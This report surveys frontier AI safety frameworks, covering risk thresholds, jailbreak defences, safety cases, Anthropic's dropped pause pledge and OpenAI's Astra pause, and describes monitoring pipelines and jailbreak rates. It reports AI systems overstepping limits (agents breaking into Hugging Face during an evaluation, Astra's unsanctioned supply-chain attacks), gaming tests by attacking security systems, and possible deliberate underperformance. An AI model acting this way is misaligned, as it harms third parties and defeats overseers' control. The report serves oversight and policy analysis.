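Collman and colleagues also object to how frameworks handle dangers that nobody has listed. DeepMind looked for the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along foreseeable paths, but they think there may be no such minimum. Deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough to create an engineered pathogen, but so might a strong ability to learn new skills, or to plan and delegate. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They argue that Anthropic could justify the omission by estimating that the chance of catastrophe is below some figure, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

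Koessler and colleagues' main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They note that it is hard to estimate the risk of rare, very damaging events and of dangers that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants and give it "an added veneer of plausibility". Participants in the discussion at the summit raised a related concern, that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

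Collman and colleagues answer that a developer should give a number even if it is a guess, show how uncertain it is, and update it as understanding improves. They point to NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop. Part of the purpose of publishing an AI company's figures is to let critics dispute them.

The reply is a good reason not to let a single estimate decide a release, but a weaker reason not to publish one. A company that says "between 0.5 and 8 points" tells the public something important, even if the range is too wide to show whether it meets a 1-point limit. Koessler and colleagues themselves encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. The disagreement over what to do when the range is that wide is harder to resolve. Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to show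 that continued scaling is reckless, and they want companies either to stop or to explain why going ahead is worth the risk. Koessler and colleagues would let a company weigh the estimate alongside other evidence, the model's benefits, and strategic considerations such as a competitor's likely release.

### Who should set the limit

Companies currently choose their own limits, although much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the decision. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set limits, and that companies should set their own where regulators haven't.

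Limits in other industries vary too widely to give AI regulators an obvious number to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch limit for the nuclear industry, for example, accepts an accident with ten times as many deaths only if it is a hundred times less likely. Regulators have based such limits on the risks people accept in daily life, on other industries' limits, or, more rarely, on cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. But a regulator would then have to decide how to weigh scientific advances against deaths, and how cautious to be when estimates of both are uncertain.

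A regulator can set two limits on risk instead of relying on one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Many industries use this approach, though critics say it is vague and stifles innovation.

Participants at the summit thought that deciding how much risk is acceptable depends on values as well as expertise. According to the OECD, they wanted governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public to take part continuously. They warned that specialists can fall into groupthink about which risks matter, and that one standard may not suit both cybercrime, which is well established, and autonomous AI, for which there is much less evidence. Some doubted that aviation and nuclear power were useful models, because AI is newer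 and has a wider range of uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

Like the older standards, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats choosing criteria as part of planning and applying them as part of risk evaluation. Within risk evaluation, it finds open problems in accepting a risk and in deciding whether to deploy a system. It also sorts problems by cause: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of what experts already agree on.

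Those categories suggest different remedies for problems with thresholds. Unreliable risk estimates are largely a scientific problem, so better data and methods should help. A company that sets no explicit risk tolerance departs from established risk management, and it could correct that now by publishing a provisional limit and the reasons for it.

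## Committing to mitigations, and to stopping without them

A threshold limits risk only if the developer has also committed to what it will do when a model reaches it. In their abstract, Buhl and colleagues name risk mitigation as a core area but do not list the practices they recommend within it. In its 2023 document, the UK government asked companies to commit to mitigations in advance and to be prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations were not in place. Promises to stop are less common than promises to add safeguards in the twelve policies METR counted.

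Someone then has to check that the mitigations are good enough. *All the lab's AI safety plans* compares what three companies required in 2025. Anthropic required its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer and board to approve a staff report on the model's capabilities. At Google DeepMind, a governance body had to approve a safety case before general deployment. OpenAI required a pause in development if it rated a model Critical.

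A developer can also act before a model reaches a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the company's critical levels but set off an early alert for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and bringing its mitigations forward.

### Limiting what users can do

The Frontier Model Forum sorts most mitigations into four groups: limiting a model's capabilities, training it to behave well, detecting and stopping misuse, and controlling access.

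A developer can limit a model's capabilities by removing dangerous material from its training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on protein models with publicly available weights. In October 2026 it reported that the filtering was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

Most other deployment mitigations leave the ability in the model and try to control its use. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, can block a request or an answer. Monitoring looks for patterns across a user's conversations that no single message would reveal. Access controls reserve some functions for users the developer has approved.

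OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows why companies use several of these at once. On OpenAI's test set of cyber jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round a model's safety rules), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made twenty would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Adding a classifier that caught nine in ten jailbreaks would cut the failure rate to 0.85%, but only if it didn't tend to miss the same requests as the refusal training.

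An attacker may find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. They could still bypass every system they tested. Hours of human effort may become a poor measure of protection, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

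### Protecting the model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and may be able to train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. All the other mitigations therefore depend on security mitigations that prevent theft of the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining ordinary security, such as written policies and physical protection, with measures designed for AI training and inference (running a trained model). Examples in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) include encryption, stronger protection for weights, and limits on which networks and tools a model can reach.

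A company may be unable to provide the strongest protection alone. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on a security level called SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. RAND called it "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. A company that promised SL5 at some future threshold would not know how to keep that promise.

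### Naming the measures or the result

A developer can name exact measures in advance, or name only the result that its measures must achieve. Outsiders can check more easily whether a developer has installed a particular classifier than whether its safeguards are "sufficient". But an exact measure can go out of date, and a developer can adopt it without reducing the risk much.

Older industries have faced the same choice. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how energy, petrochemicals and transport once relied on rules for product design. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage developers to assess safety comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. Buhl and colleagues suggest that highly specific promises may be inappropriate for more capable future AI systems, because researchers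 understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing quickly.

Anthropic's early policy mixed the two approaches. Anthropic defined its second and third sets of safeguards in detail and left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. OpenAI specifies a result, which is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old, but criticized its safeguards sections because they generally give no level of assurance and so aren't "much of a commitment".

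The criticism is fair, and the kind of measurable target that Campos and colleagues propose would partly address it. Developers could still choose their methods, but reviewers would have something definite to test. The jailbreak results show that such testing would be difficult, because a safeguard's measured strength depends on who attacks it and for how long.

### When the measures must apply

If users are the only danger, a developer can wait until release to apply its safeguards. That is too late if someone steals the model during development, or if the model itself takes harmful actions during training or testing.

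The second danger occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but was not applying them where the agents were working.

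Frameworks have been slow to cover this stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that mitigations against loss of control were underdeveloped. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its assessment and mitigation processes to released models. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the new system:

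1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) that it produces.
2. If they find a possible problem, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning.
3. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

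OpenAI requires this for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the models it covers by roughly 20%, which helps explain why companies might prefer to wait until release.

### Testing one system with a safety case

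A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, so someone still has to show that a particular model meets it. In their February 2025 post, Buhl, Hilton, Masterson and Irving recommend doing this with a safety case, in which an argument links the evidence to the claim that the model is safe.

The writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for faults and either returns it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can approve it or send it back. A company might use this process to check an upcoming model against its framework, with a third party as the red team. Later, if someone posts a jailbreak on social media, the company's response team could check whether the safety case allowed for it and decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

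Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a more detailed example, in which the risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, and supports this with evaluations, expert advice and a report from outside red-teamers. The developer allows for a year of improvement in prompting and software tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond that, it has to write a new safety case.

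They also require the developer to do more than comply with its framework. It must explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable, including why models below its capability thresholds are safe enough to release. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. It must instead show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use the ability to cause catastrophic harm, both of which are harder to establish.

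Buhl, Hilton, Masterson and Irving accept that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They don't yet know how to specify the main claim, which notation to use, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far arguments and evaluations carry over to other situations. They also ask how much developers can rely on capability evaluations, whether testers are drawing out a model's full abilities, and whether future models could deliberately underperform.

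Critics say safety cases in other industries give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. For now, the clearest use of safety cases in frontier AI is to expose weak steps in a company's reasoning.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

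In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version drops Anthropic's original pledge to temporarily pause training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

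Anthropic gives three reasons. The first is that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason is that the political climate had turned against regulation, and the third is that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. According to Firstpost, Anthropic was more direct about the commercial reason in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition".

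The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grade itself on them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that explains how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and describes any gap between its own measures and its advice to the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February.

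*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replying to the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

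Even if the old text allowed the change, the critics have a good case about trust, because a promise to stop does little good if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive. But the policy did produce results while compliance was affordable. Anthropic built better classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put the full set of safeguards into use at what it calls reasonable cost. It could have kept the pledge on paper by making the next level's requirements easy to meet, but says it declined because this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The revised policy describes more accurately what Anthropic will do, but protects the public less if the company's safeguards fall short.

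### OpenAI pauses training and restricts Astra

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test six months later, when the company had a model that might already have crossed its highest threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them case by case |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
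| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical cyber model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox (an enclosure meant to contain harmful code) and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

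OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work with Astra to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users considered higher risk.

These events are evidence that a framework can slow a company down. OpenAI tightened its controls while it was still unsure of Astra's rating, and it says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

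The evidence is weaker for thresholds that trigger a stop. The two-week pause followed an attack by models other than Astra, and OpenAI learned of the weakness from the damage the attack caused. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, but OpenAI did not recognise that Astra might be Critical until it had built a model with that level of ability. It then paused only the work that did not meet its controls.

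OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. Read as a safety case, its announcement contains a claim and some evidence but little argument. For instance, it gives the 91.5% refusal rate without explaining why that is enough for a model this capable, though OpenAI promised more detail at launch.

Some of the evidence may not carry over to other settings. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, and made this option tempting. GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the tests differ. Still, a reviewer could not infer from OpenAI's test alone that Astra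 stays within its instructions.

OpenAI now plans to revise its framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to the attack and to Astra's abilities.

Three US government agencies have also addressed the decision to resume training. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they published voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026 for developers that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. They recommend that independent auditors assess a developer's controls, and that the developer start or resume training only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The guidance leaves the final decision with the company.
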